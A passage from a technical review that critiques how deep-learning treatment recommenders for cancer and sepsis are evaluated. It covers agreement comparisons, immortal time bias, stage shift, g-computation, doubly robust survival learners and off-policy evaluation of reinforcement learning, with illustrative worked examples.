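Overlap therefore fails for every patient. Software can still produce weights, but only because its weighting model is too simple to reproduce the recommendations exactly. In *Personalized chemotherapy selection for patients with triple-negative breast cancer using deep learning*, Yang, Reshetov and colleagues (2024) used the same agreement comparison but left treatment out of the weights. They reasoned that treatment comes after the recommendation and that adjusting for it could introduce confounding.

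Zhang and colleagues could answer that agreement reflects a good match between patient and treatment. Suppose every patient has 60% survival on the treatment that BITES recommends and 40% on the other. Within each treatment group, patients treated as recommended would then have survival 20 percentage points higher. This difference would appear as a direct effect because the analysis includes which treatment a patient had, but not whether it suited her. That is a fair reply, but the benefit would then come from treatment, which the analysis was meant to rule out, and the analysis cannot distinguish a good match from a good prognosis.

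### Fewer cardiovascular deaths

For the first choice, patients treated as BITES advised also had fewer cardiovascular deaths (weighted HR 0.66, 0.45 to 0.96), a larger relative reduction than for deaths from the cancer itself (HR 0.84). Cardiovascular death is a rough negative control, so the more likely explanation is that patients treated as advised had healthier hearts to begin with. The study could not adjust for this because its variables include neither heart disease nor smoking.

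The control is imperfect, because chemotherapy and radiotherapy to the neck can damage the heart and arteries. Every patient in the chemoradiation group had chemotherapy, compared with 47% of the surgical group, so BITES might have recommended against chemoradiation for vulnerable patients, although it would have had to identify them without any information about their hearts. The second choice tests this explanation better, because its two treatments differ only in chemotherapy. For that choice, the paper reports a reduction only in deaths from the cancer, but 651 patients may be too few to show a cardiovascular effect. Chance could also have contributed to the first result, because its interval comes close to 1.

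### The balancing penalty

Schrod and colleagues designed BITES to minimise the distance between treatment arms during training, but Zhang and colleagues write that it uses its penalty to "maximize" that distance.

The mistake may be only in the wording. The distance between two groups is defined as the largest difference between them under any function from a given set, so computing it involves maximisation. Yang and colleagues describe BITES in nearly the same words. If both teams ran the original code, the error did not affect their results. If Zhang and colleagues did maximise the distance, their network did the opposite of balancing the groups, and their results are weak evidence about BITES.

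### An analysis that would have been convincing

Roth and Simon (2019), in *Using Propensity Scores to Develop and Evaluate Treatment Rules with Observational Data*, describe a sounder test. On independent data, the analyst takes the patients for whom the model advises treatment A and uses weights to compare those who received A with those who received B. The analyst then does the same for patients advised to have B. Agreement never enters the weights. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of patients advised to have each treatment, and $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the effects of A compared with B in those two groups, then

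$$\text{gain over the opposite advice} = p_A\Delta_A - p_B\Delta_B, \qquad \text{gain over giving everyone A} = -p_B\Delta_B.$$

Suppose the model recommends A for 60% of patients, in whom A would raise survival by 10 points, and B for the other 40%, in whom A would lower it by 2 points. Following the recommendations would give survival 6.8 points higher than doing the opposite, but only 0.8 points higher than giving everyone A. In their simulations, Roth and Simon compare their rules with treating everyone and treating no one.

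Zhang and colleagues came close to this test when they compared treatments within each advice group. To make it convincing, they would have needed to:

- restrict the study to sites where both treatments were common, such as the larynx and the floor of the mouth;
- start follow-up at the treatment decision, use only information available then, and keep patients who had surgery but never reached radiotherapy;
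- use hospital records that include HPV status, fitness, smoking and other illnesses;
- test the advice at other hospitals against giving everyone surgery and giving everyone chemoradiation;
- show how much hidden confounding would erase the gain, and check that cardiovascular deaths early in follow-up did not differ.

### The same test in other studies

Two months after the head and neck paper, *Development of PDAC diagnosis and prognosis evaluation models based on machine learning* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the agreement comparison to DeepSurv's advice for pancreatic cancer, in only 117 patients. Median survival was 228 days for patients whose treatment matched the advice about surgery and 187.5 days for the rest. The difference was 17 days for targeted drugs and 15 days for immunotherapy. The paper reports no weighting, yet concludes that the findings "confirm" a survival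 benefit. Surgeons operate on pancreatic cancer mainly when the patient is fit enough and the tumour is removable, so the two surgery groups probably differed before treatment.

Fei and colleagues (2026) call the study by Zhang and colleagues the closest to their own, but they use agreement between the model's advice and the treatments patients received more cautiously. They do not claim that patients treated as advised lived longer. Their model still leaves out performance status, although the Toronto records contain it for nearly every patient.

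## Judging advice on treatment order: surgery first or drugs first

The head and neck model chose between treatments, but other models recommend the order of treatments that a patient may have anyway. Many women with early breast cancer have both surgery and chemotherapy, and doctors can give the drugs after the operation (adjuvant) or before it (neoadjuvant). Giving the drugs first can shrink a tumour enough for the surgeon to save the breast, and it shows whether the cancer responds. But it also delays the operation, which might give a resistant cancer time to spread.

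The order of treatments is harder to study from patient records than the choice of treatment, because the first treatment affects who goes on to the second, which operation they have, and the recorded stage of the cancer.

### Patients who never reach the second step

A patient who plans to have drugs and then surgery may die before the operation, or her cancer may grow until surgeons cannot remove it. US cancer registries record treatment order with a code defined by NAACCR, the body that sets their data standards. Code 2 means drugs before surgery and code 3 means drugs after surgery. Code 0 covers patients who did not have both, whether they had chemotherapy but never reached surgery or had no treatment at all. An analyst who uses code 2 to define the drugs-first group therefore leaves out the patients who had chemotherapy but never reached surgery.

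Suppose 1,000 patients start with surgery and 1,000 start with drugs, and 600 in each group are alive at five years. Eighty of the drugs-first patients never reach surgery, and only eight of them survive. If the analyst excludes those 80, 592 of the remaining 920 are alive, or 64.3%, so starting with drugs appears to add 4.3 percentage points. The analyst might also exclude surgery-first patients who never start chemotherapy after surgery. If there are 100 of them and 40 survive, survival among the other 900 is 62.2%. The false advantage shrinks to 2.1 points, and with different numbers it could reverse.

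Studies described as target trial emulations can still have this problem. *Neoadjuvant radiotherapy vs up front surgery* used that framework with Taiwanese registries to study rectal cancer, but it included only patients who had curative surgery, which left out anyone whose cancer became inoperable during radiotherapy.

Newer cancer registry records can help in judging advice on treatment order because they can include patients who never had the intended surgery. *Neoadjuvant Therapy*, an entry in the Kentucky Cancer Registry's manual, describes an item that records treatment given before "intended or performed" surgery for cancers diagnosed from 2021 onwards.

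Results also depend on when follow-up starts. *Impact on Survival of Early Versus Late Initiation of Adjuvant Chemotherapy* compared starting chemotherapy within four weeks of pancreatic cancer surgery with starting four to eight weeks after it, and found similar survival. When follow-up instead began at the first dose, longer waits seemed to improve survival in patients with cancer in their lymph nodes. That analysis excluded patients who died while waiting, a form of the selection that causes immortal time bias.

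As one remedy, Hansford and colleagues describe redefining the strategies so that the analyst can tell them apart at time zero. For treatment order, the analyst would compare patients whose first treatment is surgery with patients whose first treatment is drugs, whatever happens afterwards. Eligibility should depend on whether the cancer looked operable at diagnosis, not on whether surgery took place.

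### Stage measured before treatment in one group and after it in the other

In the surgery-first group, the lymph nodes removed during the operation show how far the cancer had spread before treatment, whereas in the drugs-first group they show how much cancer remained in the nodes after drug treatment.

The randomised B-18 trial assigned 1,523 women with operable breast cancer to four cycles of chemotherapy either before or after surgery. *Pre-Op Therapy in Breast Cancer* (Wolmark, 2007) reports that 42% of the surgery-first group had cancer-free lymph nodes at surgery, compared with 60% of the drugs-first group. Random assignment had made the groups alike, so the drugs explain the difference.

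This shift can make drugs first look harmful. The table combines the trial's two percentages with invented survival figures for 1,000 women in each group. It assumes that treatment order has no effect on survival, and that women whose nodes the drugs cleared survive more often than other node-positive women but less often than women whose nodes were clear from the start.

| Nodes at surgery | Surgery first: women | Alive at ten years | Drugs first: women | Alive at ten years |
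|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 420 | 80% | 600 | 77% |
| Cancer | 580 | 60% | 400 | 55.5% |
| All women | 1,000 | 68.4% | 1,000 | 68.4% |

Survival is the same overall, but it looks worse with drugs first in both rows. An analyst who adjusted for the nodes found at surgery would report survival about 3.7 points lower with drugs first.

Registries try to limit the problem. Under SEER's *General Rules*, an archived training module, staff record node involvement from the pathology report for surgery-first patients, and the most extensive involvement found before or after treatment for drugs-first patients. This still leaves a mismatch. In B-18, doctors judged 74% of women node-negative before treatment, but pathologists confirmed this in far fewer of those who had surgery first. If drugs clear a small, undetected deposit, the record shows no node involvement.

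The number of positive nodes is a worse input, as it was in the head and neck study. A companion page of SEER's *General Rules* bases the count on pathology alone, so in the drugs-first group it is measured after treatment.

### Response to the drugs decides the operation

The main evidence on treatment order in early breast cancer is *Long-term outcomes for neoadjuvant versus adjuvant chemotherapy in early breast cancer* (Asselain, Barlow, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018), which pooled individual data on 4,756 women from ten randomised trials. Doctors had planned breast-conserving treatment for equal numbers in each group, but 65% of the drugs-first group had it, compared with 49% of the surgery-first group. How well tumours responded to the drugs explains much of the difference. In the drugs-first group, 83% of women whose tumours disappeared on examination kept the breast, compared with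 42% of those whose tumours grew or barely shrank.

The order of treatment therefore partly determines the type of operation. If an analyst compares only women who had breast-conserving surgery, the drugs-first group will include disproportionately many women whose tumours responded well. Adjusting for the type of operation also removes any effect that the order has through the choice of operation.

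Good survival among responders is not evidence for drugs first either, because response is partly a sign that a woman would have done well with either order. In B-18, ten-year survival was 86% in women whose tumours had disappeared under the microscope and 66% in the other drugs-first women, but survival was almost the same in the randomised drugs-first and surgery-first groups. *Preoperative chemotherapy* (2008) reports a second trial, B-27, in which adding another drug before surgery raised the share of these complete responses from 13% to 26% without significantly improving survival.

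### BITES and 94,487 women with breast cancer

A 2024 study trained BITES and five other models on records of 94,487 women to advise who should have drug treatment before surgery. In the agreement comparison, after weighting, women treated as BITES advised had an HR of 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.64), a risk difference of 21.5 (18.9 to 24.0) and a difference in RMST of 21.5 (19.4 to 23.8). The last two differences are presumably in percentage points and months, the units used in a similar study of breast surgery. BITES favoured drugs first for women with larger tumours, more positive nodes, stage IIB or IIIB disease, or triple-negative cancer, which lacks the three receptors that common breast cancer drugs target.

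A 21-point gain is very large for a change in treatment order, about as large as the survival gap in B-18 between women with a complete response and the rest.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Under proportional hazards, an HR of 0.51 can produce a gap of 21.5 points only if at most about 45% of women treated against the advice survive to the horizon, but 59% were alive after 15 years in the pooled trials. The discrepancy would be smaller if the HR were at the low end of the interval or if the study population had more advanced cancer. The BITES results in the similar study, *Individualized Analysis of Nipple‐Sparing Mastectomy Versus Modified Radical Mastectomy Using Deep Learning*, contradict each other more plainly. The weighted HR of 1.05 suggests no benefit, but the risk difference is 17 points in favour of following the advice.

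### What the randomised trials allow

In the trials that Asselain and colleagues pooled, both groups received the same chemotherapy. Their 15-year results were:

| Outcome | Drugs first | Surgery first | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 40.9% | 41.2% | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.15) |
| Death from breast cancer | 34.4% | 33.7% | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.18) |
| Distant recurrence | 38.2% | 38.0% | 1.02 (0.92 to 1.14) |
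| Local recurrence | 21.4% | 15.9% | 1.37 (1.17 to 1.61) |

*Neoadjuvant chemotherapy for invasive breast cancer*, from the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, lists two other meta-analyses that also found no difference in overall survival.

A zero average does not refute individual advice. Let $p_D$ and $p_S$ be the shares of women advised to have drugs first and surgery first, and $\Delta_D$ and $\Delta_S$ the effects of drugs first on survival in those two groups. If the BITES result were causal and the average effect were zero, then

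$$p_D\Delta_D + p_S\Delta_S = 0, \qquad p_D\Delta_D - p_S\Delta_S = 21.5.$$

So $p_D\Delta_D$ is 10.75 points. If BITES advised each order for half the women, drugs first would raise survival by 21.5 points in the half advised to have it and lower it by 21.5 points in the other half. If BITES advised drugs first for only 20%, that order would raise survival by 54 points in those women and lower it by 13 in the rest. Either way, following the advice would save almost 11 more women per hundred than giving everyone the same order.

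Effects this large should be visible in the trials if ordinary tumour characteristics predict them. The confidence interval for the difference in 15-year mortality implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference in effect between two halves of the women would have a standard error of about 3.6. Effects of +21.5 and −21.5 points differ by 43, or 12 standard errors. Asselain and colleagues found that the effect on distant recurrence or breast cancer death did not vary significantly with any tumour characteristic they measured. These included size, node status, grade and hormone receptors, which overlap heavily with the features that guided BITES.

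Analyzing subgroups defined by one characteristic could miss a more complicated pattern. Suppose drugs first was the right order for 60% of node-positive women and 40% of node-negative women, with gains and losses of 21.5 points as before. The average effect of drugs first would be +4.3 points in node-positive women and −4.3 points in node-negative women, and trials of this size would detect that difference only about two times in three. Such a pattern is less likely because no variation was seen by size, grade or receptors, though many of the women had no recorded grade or receptor status.

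Age is the best candidate for a real difference. Wolmark's slides, *Preoperative Chemotherapy, NSABP Protocols B-18 and B-27*, give these deaths over about 16 years of B-18:

| Age | Surgery first | Drugs first | HR for drugs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 167 of 388 (43.0%) | 139 of 381 (36.5%) | 0.81 |
| 50 and over | 148 of 363 (40.8%) | 171 of 361 (47.4%) | 1.23 |

The test for a difference between the age groups gave a p-value of 0.01, and Wolmark called the finding "enigmatic". Neither group's hazard ratio was significant on its own, and only the older women received tamoxifen. Even if these estimates are correct, giving drugs first to women under 50 and surgery first to the others would lower mortality by 6.6 percentage points compared with doing the opposite, which is less than a third of the gain attributed to BITES.

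The trials are limited because they enrolled women between 1983 and 2002, none of whom received trastuzumab, and only one trial used the more effective combination of two main drug classes. Doctors can now choose later drugs based on how the tumour responded to earlier ones, so giving drugs first could have an advantage that these trials did not test. Evidence of such an advantage would support a plan with several decisions, not the order alone.

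In the trials, giving drugs first also let more women keep the breast but led to more local recurrence. In the two trials where many responders skipped surgery, local recurrence at ten years was 33.7% with drugs first and 20.4% with surgery first. In the other eight it was 15.1% and 11.9%. Many women will choose between the orders because of these outcomes, which a recommender based only on survival leaves out.

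A recent trial in colon cancer gave a similar result. According to BJS Academy's *Neoadjuvant chemotherapy versus upfront surgery in patients with locally advanced colon cancer* (2026), three-year disease-free survival in 248 patients was 87% in one group and 83% in the other (p = 0.36). Fewer drugs-first patients met the criteria for chemotherapy after surgery (59% against 73%), so the first treatment again affected the second. However, Painter (2026) reports in *Neoadjuvant chemotherapy does not improve disease-free survival* that giving drugs first may shorten survival when the tumour has a defect in mismatch repair, a DNA repair system. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that one measured feature of the tumour may matter more than a long list of general characteristics when choosing the order of treatment.

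### The 2025 emulation that found harm

In *Operational Survival Deficit of Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, Guan, Jian and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion from the BITES study. They matched 26,946 women in SEER and found that survival was 3.6 percentage points lower with drugs first than with surgery first (HR 1.32, 1.24 to 1.40). They suggest that survival was equal in trials but not in everyday practice because of treatment delays and poor adherence.

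That explanation is possible, and Guan and colleagues rightly "reconstructed clinical baselines" to deal with immortal time and stage shift, and added an analysis starting at six months. Immortal time is unlikely to have caused their result, because requiring women to survive until surgery would normally make giving drugs first look better, not worse.

Staging is the greater concern, because the reconstruction works only if stage in both groups comes from examinations before treatment. If women who had surgery first are staged from their pathology results, while women who had drugs first are staged from clinical findings alone, some of the drugs-first women labelled node-negative will have undetected cancer in their nodes. In the invented example above, stage shift alone produced a deficit of almost the same size.

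Hidden confounding is another possibility, since doctors may give drugs first when a tumour is growing fast or looks hard to remove. The HR of 1.32 has an E-value between about 1.7 and 2.0, depending on how common death was.

The six-month analysis is less reassuring than it seems. Its HR of 1.39 has an interval of 1.06 to 1.81, more than four times as wide on the log scale as the main result's. That implies roughly one-twentieth as many deaths as in the main analysis, far fewer than would remain after removing only the first six months. The analysis probably covers a subgroup, perhaps the young women with triple-negative cancer whom the paper discusses just before it.

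The two studies of records point in opposite directions for many of the same women:

| Patients | BITES study | Guan and colleagues | Pooled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in the nodes | More likely to benefit from drugs first | Worse survival with drugs first (HR 1.39) | No significant variation by node status |
| Triple-negative cancer | More likely to benefit from drugs first | Worst survival in young women (HR 1.87) | No significant variation by hormone receptors |
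| Large tumours | More likely to benefit from drugs first | Little difference in medium tumours, worse survival in large ones | No significant variation by size |

Guan and colleagues recommend stronger drugs for high-risk triple-negative cancer, not simply surgery first. Even so, the trials support neither study's pattern, and at least one of the two studies must be wrong about many patients unless differences in the women or drugs studied explain the conflict.

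### Whether and when to operate on metastatic cancer

When breast cancer has already spread to distant organs at diagnosis, doctors also disagree about whether to remove the breast tumour at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural network provides personalized treatment recommendations*, built two DeepSurv-type networks from SEER records of 10,135 women. The first is meant to guide the decision whether to operate, and the second is meant to guide whether women who will have surgery should have it before or after drugs.

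All the women had chemotherapy. Of these, 7,605 had no surgery, 1,273 had surgery after drug treatment, and 1,257 had surgery before chemotherapy. Compared with no surgery, the adjusted hazard ratio for death was 0.50 for drugs then surgery and 0.65 for surgery then chemotherapy. Immortal time bias would produce the same ranking, because women who died or became too ill for surgery during drug treatment stayed in the no-surgery group. The study excluded women who survived less than a month, but this does not cover the months before a planned operation.

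Li and colleagues tested the advice by comparing women who were treated as advised with those who were not, and reported no weighting for this comparison. In the test data, women treated as advised had an HR of 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) for the surgery decision and 0.77 (0.60 to 0.98) for the order of treatment. The inputs included income and marital status but not general fitness. The second network was trained only on women who had completed both steps, so its advice does not account for the chance that a new patient will never reach the second step.

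Some of the clinical conclusions rest on very few patients. The paper states that women aged 80 or over could not benefit from surgery, whether or not they had drugs first. Its percentages imply that only about 14 women of that age had drugs and then surgery. A non-significant result in a group this small cannot rule out a benefit.

Randomised trials give little support to the large effects in the records. Li and colleagues cite one trial, MF07-01, that found longer survival with surgery, and several that did not. Timing does not explain the disagreement, because surgeons operated soon after diagnosis in both MF07-01 and POSYTIVE, and only MF07-01 found a benefit. In EA2108, surgeons operated after a period of drug treatment, the sequence with the best survival in the records, but survival did not improve. Some women may still benefit from surgery, but a model needs to identify them in trial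 data before doctors rely on it to recommend an operation.

### A checklist for claims about order

1. Does follow-up start when doctors and patients choose the order, before either treatment begins?
2. Does each group include everyone who started that order, including patients who never reached the second step? The study should report how many did not, and why.
3. Did both groups receive the same drugs? If not, the comparison mixes order with choice of treatment.
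4. Do stage, tumour size and node status come from the same kind of examination before treatment in both groups? Counts of positive nodes from surgery fail this test.
5. Has the analyst kept response to drugs and the type of operation out of the adjustment variables?
6. What average effect does the same analysis give, and does it agree with randomised trials of similar patients and drugs?
7. If the average is near zero, how large must the opposing gains and losses be, and do trial subgroups show them?
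8. Does the advice beat giving everyone surgery first and giving everyone drugs first, on patients from a trial if possible?
9. Does the study report local recurrence, the extent of surgery and side effects alongside survival?

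## Judging treatment plans that change over time

Doctors often revise a treatment plan as the patient's condition changes. For example, a woman may have an invasive infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. Doctors usually start vancomycin before the laboratory has confirmed the cause. Because vancomycin can damage the kidneys, they check her kidney function a few days later and decide whether to continue the drug or switch to another. The first drug therefore affects her kidney function, which affects both that decision and her chance of survival. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback.

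### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Suppose 1,000 patients start vancomycin and 1,000 start another antibiotic, and the first choice is unrelated to prognosis. Both drugs control the infection equally well. All patients survive to day 3, when 40% of the vancomycin group and 20% of the other group have damaged kidneys. Doctors then choose vancomycin as the second drug for 80% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of those with damaged kidneys. Whichever second drug they receive, 90% of patients with healthy kidneys on day 3 survive to day 30, compared with 60% of those with damaged kidneys.

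| First drug | Kidneys on day 3 | Patients | Stayed on the same drug | Of these, alive on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin | Healthy | 600 | 480 | 432 |
| Vancomycin | Damaged | 400 | 80 | 48 |
| Other | Healthy | 800 | 160 | 144 |
| Other | Damaged | 200 | 160 | 96 |

If everyone had vancomycin throughout, 78% would survive. If nobody had it, 84% would.

An analyst who ignores kidney function finds survival of 85.7% (480 of 560) in patients who stayed on vancomycin and 75% (240 of 320) in those who never had it. Vancomycin seems to add almost 11 percentage points to survival because doctors stopped it in most patients whose kidneys were failing.

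An analyst who adjusts for kidney function compares patients with the same kidney status and finds no difference. As with tumour shrinkage in the earlier example, the adjusted estimate leaves out the harm that vancomycin did through the kidneys. The adjustment can also introduce selection bias.

### G-computation and weighting over two decisions

G-computation starts from the last decision and works backwards. The analyst first estimates survival for each kidney status under the planned second drug, which gives 90% and 60%. The next step averages these figures over the kidney damage that the planned first drug would cause:

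$$\text{vancomycin throughout: } 0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 78\%,$$
$$\text{other drug throughout: } 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 84\%.$$

When there are many patient characteristics, a regression or neural network replaces the table at each step. It predicts survival from the patient's history up to the last decision, and the analyst then uses those predictions as the outcome for the decision before that.

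Weighting uses only patients who followed the plan and divides by the probability of each choice they received. A patient with healthy kidneys who stayed on vancomycin gets a weight of $1/(0.5 \times 0.8) = 2.5$, and one with damaged kidneys gets $1/(0.5 \times 0.2) = 10$. The 560 patients then represent all 2,000, and weighted survival is

$$\frac{432 \times 2.5 + 48 \times 10}{480 \times 2.5 + 80 \times 10} = \frac{1{,}560}{2{,}000} = 78\%.$$

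The same calculation gives 84% for the other drug.

Both methods assume no hidden confounding at either decision. Akushevich, Arbeev and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Effects of Time-Dependent Treatments in Older Patients*, applied weighting over time to 122,822 older people with lung cancer, whose other illnesses influence treatment and can worsen because of it. They found that adjustment changed the estimated effects only slightly, and suggest that either selection was weak or their variables missed much of what determined treatment. The second explanation is plausible because their variables include no measure of general fitness.

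### A doubly robust learner for survival under a plan

The single-decision learners described earlier cannot handle this feedback. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that can. The analyst picks a starting point, such as 24 hours after admission to intensive care, and two plans that each fix the next few treatment decisions. After this window, care follows its usual course. The method estimates the difference between the two plans in survival to a later time, among patients with the same history at the starting point. A short window makes the question more realistic, since few doctors would commit to a drug for a month. It also means that more patients will have followed the plan.

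Dropout must be modeled step by step, like the choice of drug. Suppose half the patients with damaged kidneys move to another hospital after day 3 and disappear from the records. The weighted estimate of survival for patients who stay on vancomycin throughout then rises from 78% to 82.5%. A censoring model that uses only information from day 0 cannot correct this, because the kidney damage happened later. A model that includes kidney function on day 3 doubles the weight of the remaining patients with damaged kidneys and brings the estimate back to 78%.

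The method makes five assumptions, which extend the earlier ones for a single treatment to every step:

1. Consistency holds for the whole planned sequence.
2. There is no hidden confounding at any decision in the window.
3. Overlap holds at each decision in the window among patients still on the plan.
4. Until the horizon, dropout is unrelated to prognosis given everything recorded up to that moment.
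5. Until the horizon, every kind of patient had some chance of staying in follow-up.

As in the Deep Survival Learner, a network learns from a pseudo-outcome. For one plan this is

$$\varphi = m_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} R_k\,\big(Y_{k+1}\,m_{k+1} - m_k\big).$$

Here $m_k$ is the predicted chance of surviving to the horizon $\tau$, given the history up to decision $k$ and the rest of the plan, and $m_\tau = 1$. $Y_{k+1}$ is 1 if the patient survives the next interval. For patients who have followed the plan and stayed in follow-up so far, $R_k$ is one over the probability of doing so, and for all other patients it is zero. Each term corrects the earlier prediction using what happened next.

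In the example, the value for a patient who stays on vancomycin with healthy kidneys and survives is $0.78 + 2(0.90 - 0.78) + 2.5(1 - 0.90) = 1.27$. The value for a patient who stays on it with damaged kidneys and dies is $0.78 + 2(0.60 - 0.78) + 10(0 - 0.60) = -5.58$. The average over all patients is still 0.78, but a few patients who received an unusual treatment strongly influence it.

The average is correct if all the survival predictions are correct, or if the treatment and censoring models are both correct. The Deep Survival Learner offers less protection because it always needs a correct censoring model.

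### What the experiments found

Garriga and colleagues tested the method on fully simulated patients and on real intensive care histories with simulated treatments and outcomes. They compared treating patients at every decision point in the window with not treating them at all. The table shows the typical error in a patient's predicted effect, in percentage points of survival.

| Planned decisions | Horizon | Simulated patients: best rival | Simulated patients: new method | Real histories: best rival | Real histories: new method |
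|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 steps | 5.8 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3 steps | 5.4 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4 steps | 4.7 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 4.7 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The new method had the lowest error in every row, by 9–48% on the simulated patients and 23–37% on the real histories. Only the gain for simulated patients with three planned decisions could easily be due to chance.

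Those percentages are little help in judging whether the predictions could guide treatment. The true effects had a standard deviation of 3.7 to 4.2 points in the simulated patients and 5.0 to 5.9 points in the other dataset. Predicting the correct average effect for every patient would have produced errors of the same size, so with three planned decisions the method was roughly as accurate as using that average for everyone. In tests on the real histories, 59–76% of its advantage in squared error over two of the competing methods came from estimating the average better. Its predictions did contain some information about individual patients, since their correlations with the true effects were 0.36 to 0.74.

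Garriga and colleagues also deliberately misspecified some of the component models. When the treatment and censoring models ignored patients' histories, plain weighting's error grew five- to twelvefold. The new method's error did not increase with two planned decisions but doubled with three. Double robustness protects fully only if the other models are correct, which is harder to achieve over a longer period.

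Their real-data test used 8,243 intensive care patients on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They predicted survival if doctors continued the drugs for six more hours. The new method tied with g-computation at 24 hours and had a 5.7% lower Brier score than the next-best method at 48 hours. They could not test predictions for stopping the drugs, because only 23 patients in the whole cohort stopped and died within 48 hours. The treatment effect is therefore unverified, because it depends on both survival predictions and only one was tested.

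### How quickly the data run out

If doctors choose between two equally likely options at each decision, the number of patients who follow any one plan halves every time:

| Decisions | Share following one plan | Patients out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 156 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |

If 8% of the 156 patients who followed a six-step plan die, that is about 12 deaths, too few to estimate how the plan's effect varies with age or kidney function. In practice, the choices at each step are rarely equally likely. If doctors make the planned choice 90% of the time at each step, 53% of patients follow all six steps, but if they make it 10% of the time, only one in a million does.

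In Garriga and colleagues' simulation, 27.2% of patients followed the always-treat plan over two decisions and 11.5% over three. With three decisions and the longer horizon, the effective sample size for plain weighting was 116 out of 1,200 patients. This shortage of data does not show up in G-computation, which returns a survival figure for any plan, even one that nobody followed, by extrapolating from patients who had other treatments.

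### Recurrent networks and transformers

Most neural networks for treatment sequences, including several that Garriga and colleagues describe, do not handle censoring. Recurrent marginal structural networks use weighting, and G-Net simulates a patient's future measurements, a form of g-computation. The Counterfactual Recurrent Network and the Causal Transformer are trained to balance their internal representations of patients who received different treatments. These models generally assume that every patient's outcome is known, which is reasonable for tomorrow's blood pressure but rarely for survival. If 20 of 100 patients die and 40 leave follow-up early, dropping those 40 gives a mortality of 33%, while counting them as survivors gives 20%.

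An earlier recurrent survival model by Zhu and Gallego (2022) does allow for censoring, but it assumes that treatment does not affect later measurements. In the MRSA example, that would mean vancomycin could not damage the kidneys.

Liu, Hunold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating treatment effects for time-to-treatment antibiotic stewardship in sepsis*, used a recurrent network called T4 to recommend when to give antibiotics in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. T4 predicts an organ failure score, not survival time. In another agreement comparison, using two intensive care databases, patients who received antibiotics when T4 recommended them died less often than those who did not. Liu and colleagues matched patients on measurements taken before the treatment period, but this matching cannot correct for changes during that period that affected both the timing of antibiotics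 and survival.

### The MRSA study

In *Optimizing Dynamic Antibiotic Treatment Strategies against Invasive Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus Aureus Infections*, Jun, Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied the vancomycin decision in a Florida hospital system. They recorded whether each patient was on vancomycin at three points: before the culture result, about three days after it, and a week later. There were eight possible treatment sequences, but only 427 patients and 33 deaths. More than half the patients (240) had vancomycin at all three points, and only six never had it.

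Jun and colleagues first used a causal survival forest to compare patients who changed antibiotic at any point with those who did not, and reported that changing lowered the probability of death by 7.6 percentage points. In the raw data, however, deaths were 7.5 points more common among those who switched. Of the 174 patients who started on vancomycin and had another antibiotic at one or both later points, 21 died (12.1%), compared with 11 of the 240 who stayed on vancomycin (4.6%). The paper defines the forest's outcome as days to death, so the negative estimate probably means worse survival, and they seem to have misread the sign.

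The paper also used g-computation, with kidney damage as a time-varying confounder. This estimated 30-day mortality at 5.0% if everyone stayed on vancomycin and 14.6% if nobody had it or everyone switched right after the first period. If the sign is wrong, both methods favour staying on vancomycin, contrary to the paper's first conclusion.

Neither result is strong evidence for doing so. The forest adjusted only for characteristics known at the start of the infection, so patients who switched because they were deteriorating would make switching look harmful. The study also kept only patients who reached the third time point, which reduced the sample from 817 to 427 and left out anyone who died or went home earlier. It found no clear sign that the effect varied between patients (AUTOC 0.01, standard error 0.06), but with only 33 deaths it was very unlikely to detect such variation.

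### Reinforcement learning and the AI Clinician

Reinforcement learning searches for the best rule instead of comparing plans chosen in advance. The analyst defines a patient's state, the available actions and a reward, such as points for survival. In Q-learning, a common version, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = E\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Like g-computation, this works backwards from the outcome, but at each step it assumes that the action with the highest estimated value will follow.

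The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful recommendations from intensive care data. According to *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the AI Clinician would have given vasopressors to 14.1% of patients in the first two hours, compared with 10.7% in practice.

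Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate favours those that few patients received. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 criticism that, in the sickest patients, common treatments have reliably poor results, while rare ones can look good by chance. Suppose 40% of such patients survive whatever doctors do, and 20 rare dose combinations each have five patients. The chance that at least one combination has four or five survivors is 84%. The algorithm would recommend that combination, which might be dangerous, over the standard treatment.

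Developers usually judge such rules by off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under the rule. Many versions use the same weights as above, multiplied over every decision. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how this can give a terrible rule a high score. Suppose 900 patients have mild sepsis and 95% survive, while 100 are critically ill and 50% survive. Doctors treated all the critical patients. A rule that leaves them untreated matches none of their records, so those patients get a weight of zero. If the weights of the remaining patients are rescaled to add up to one, the rule's estimated survival is 95%, compared with 90.5% under actual care.

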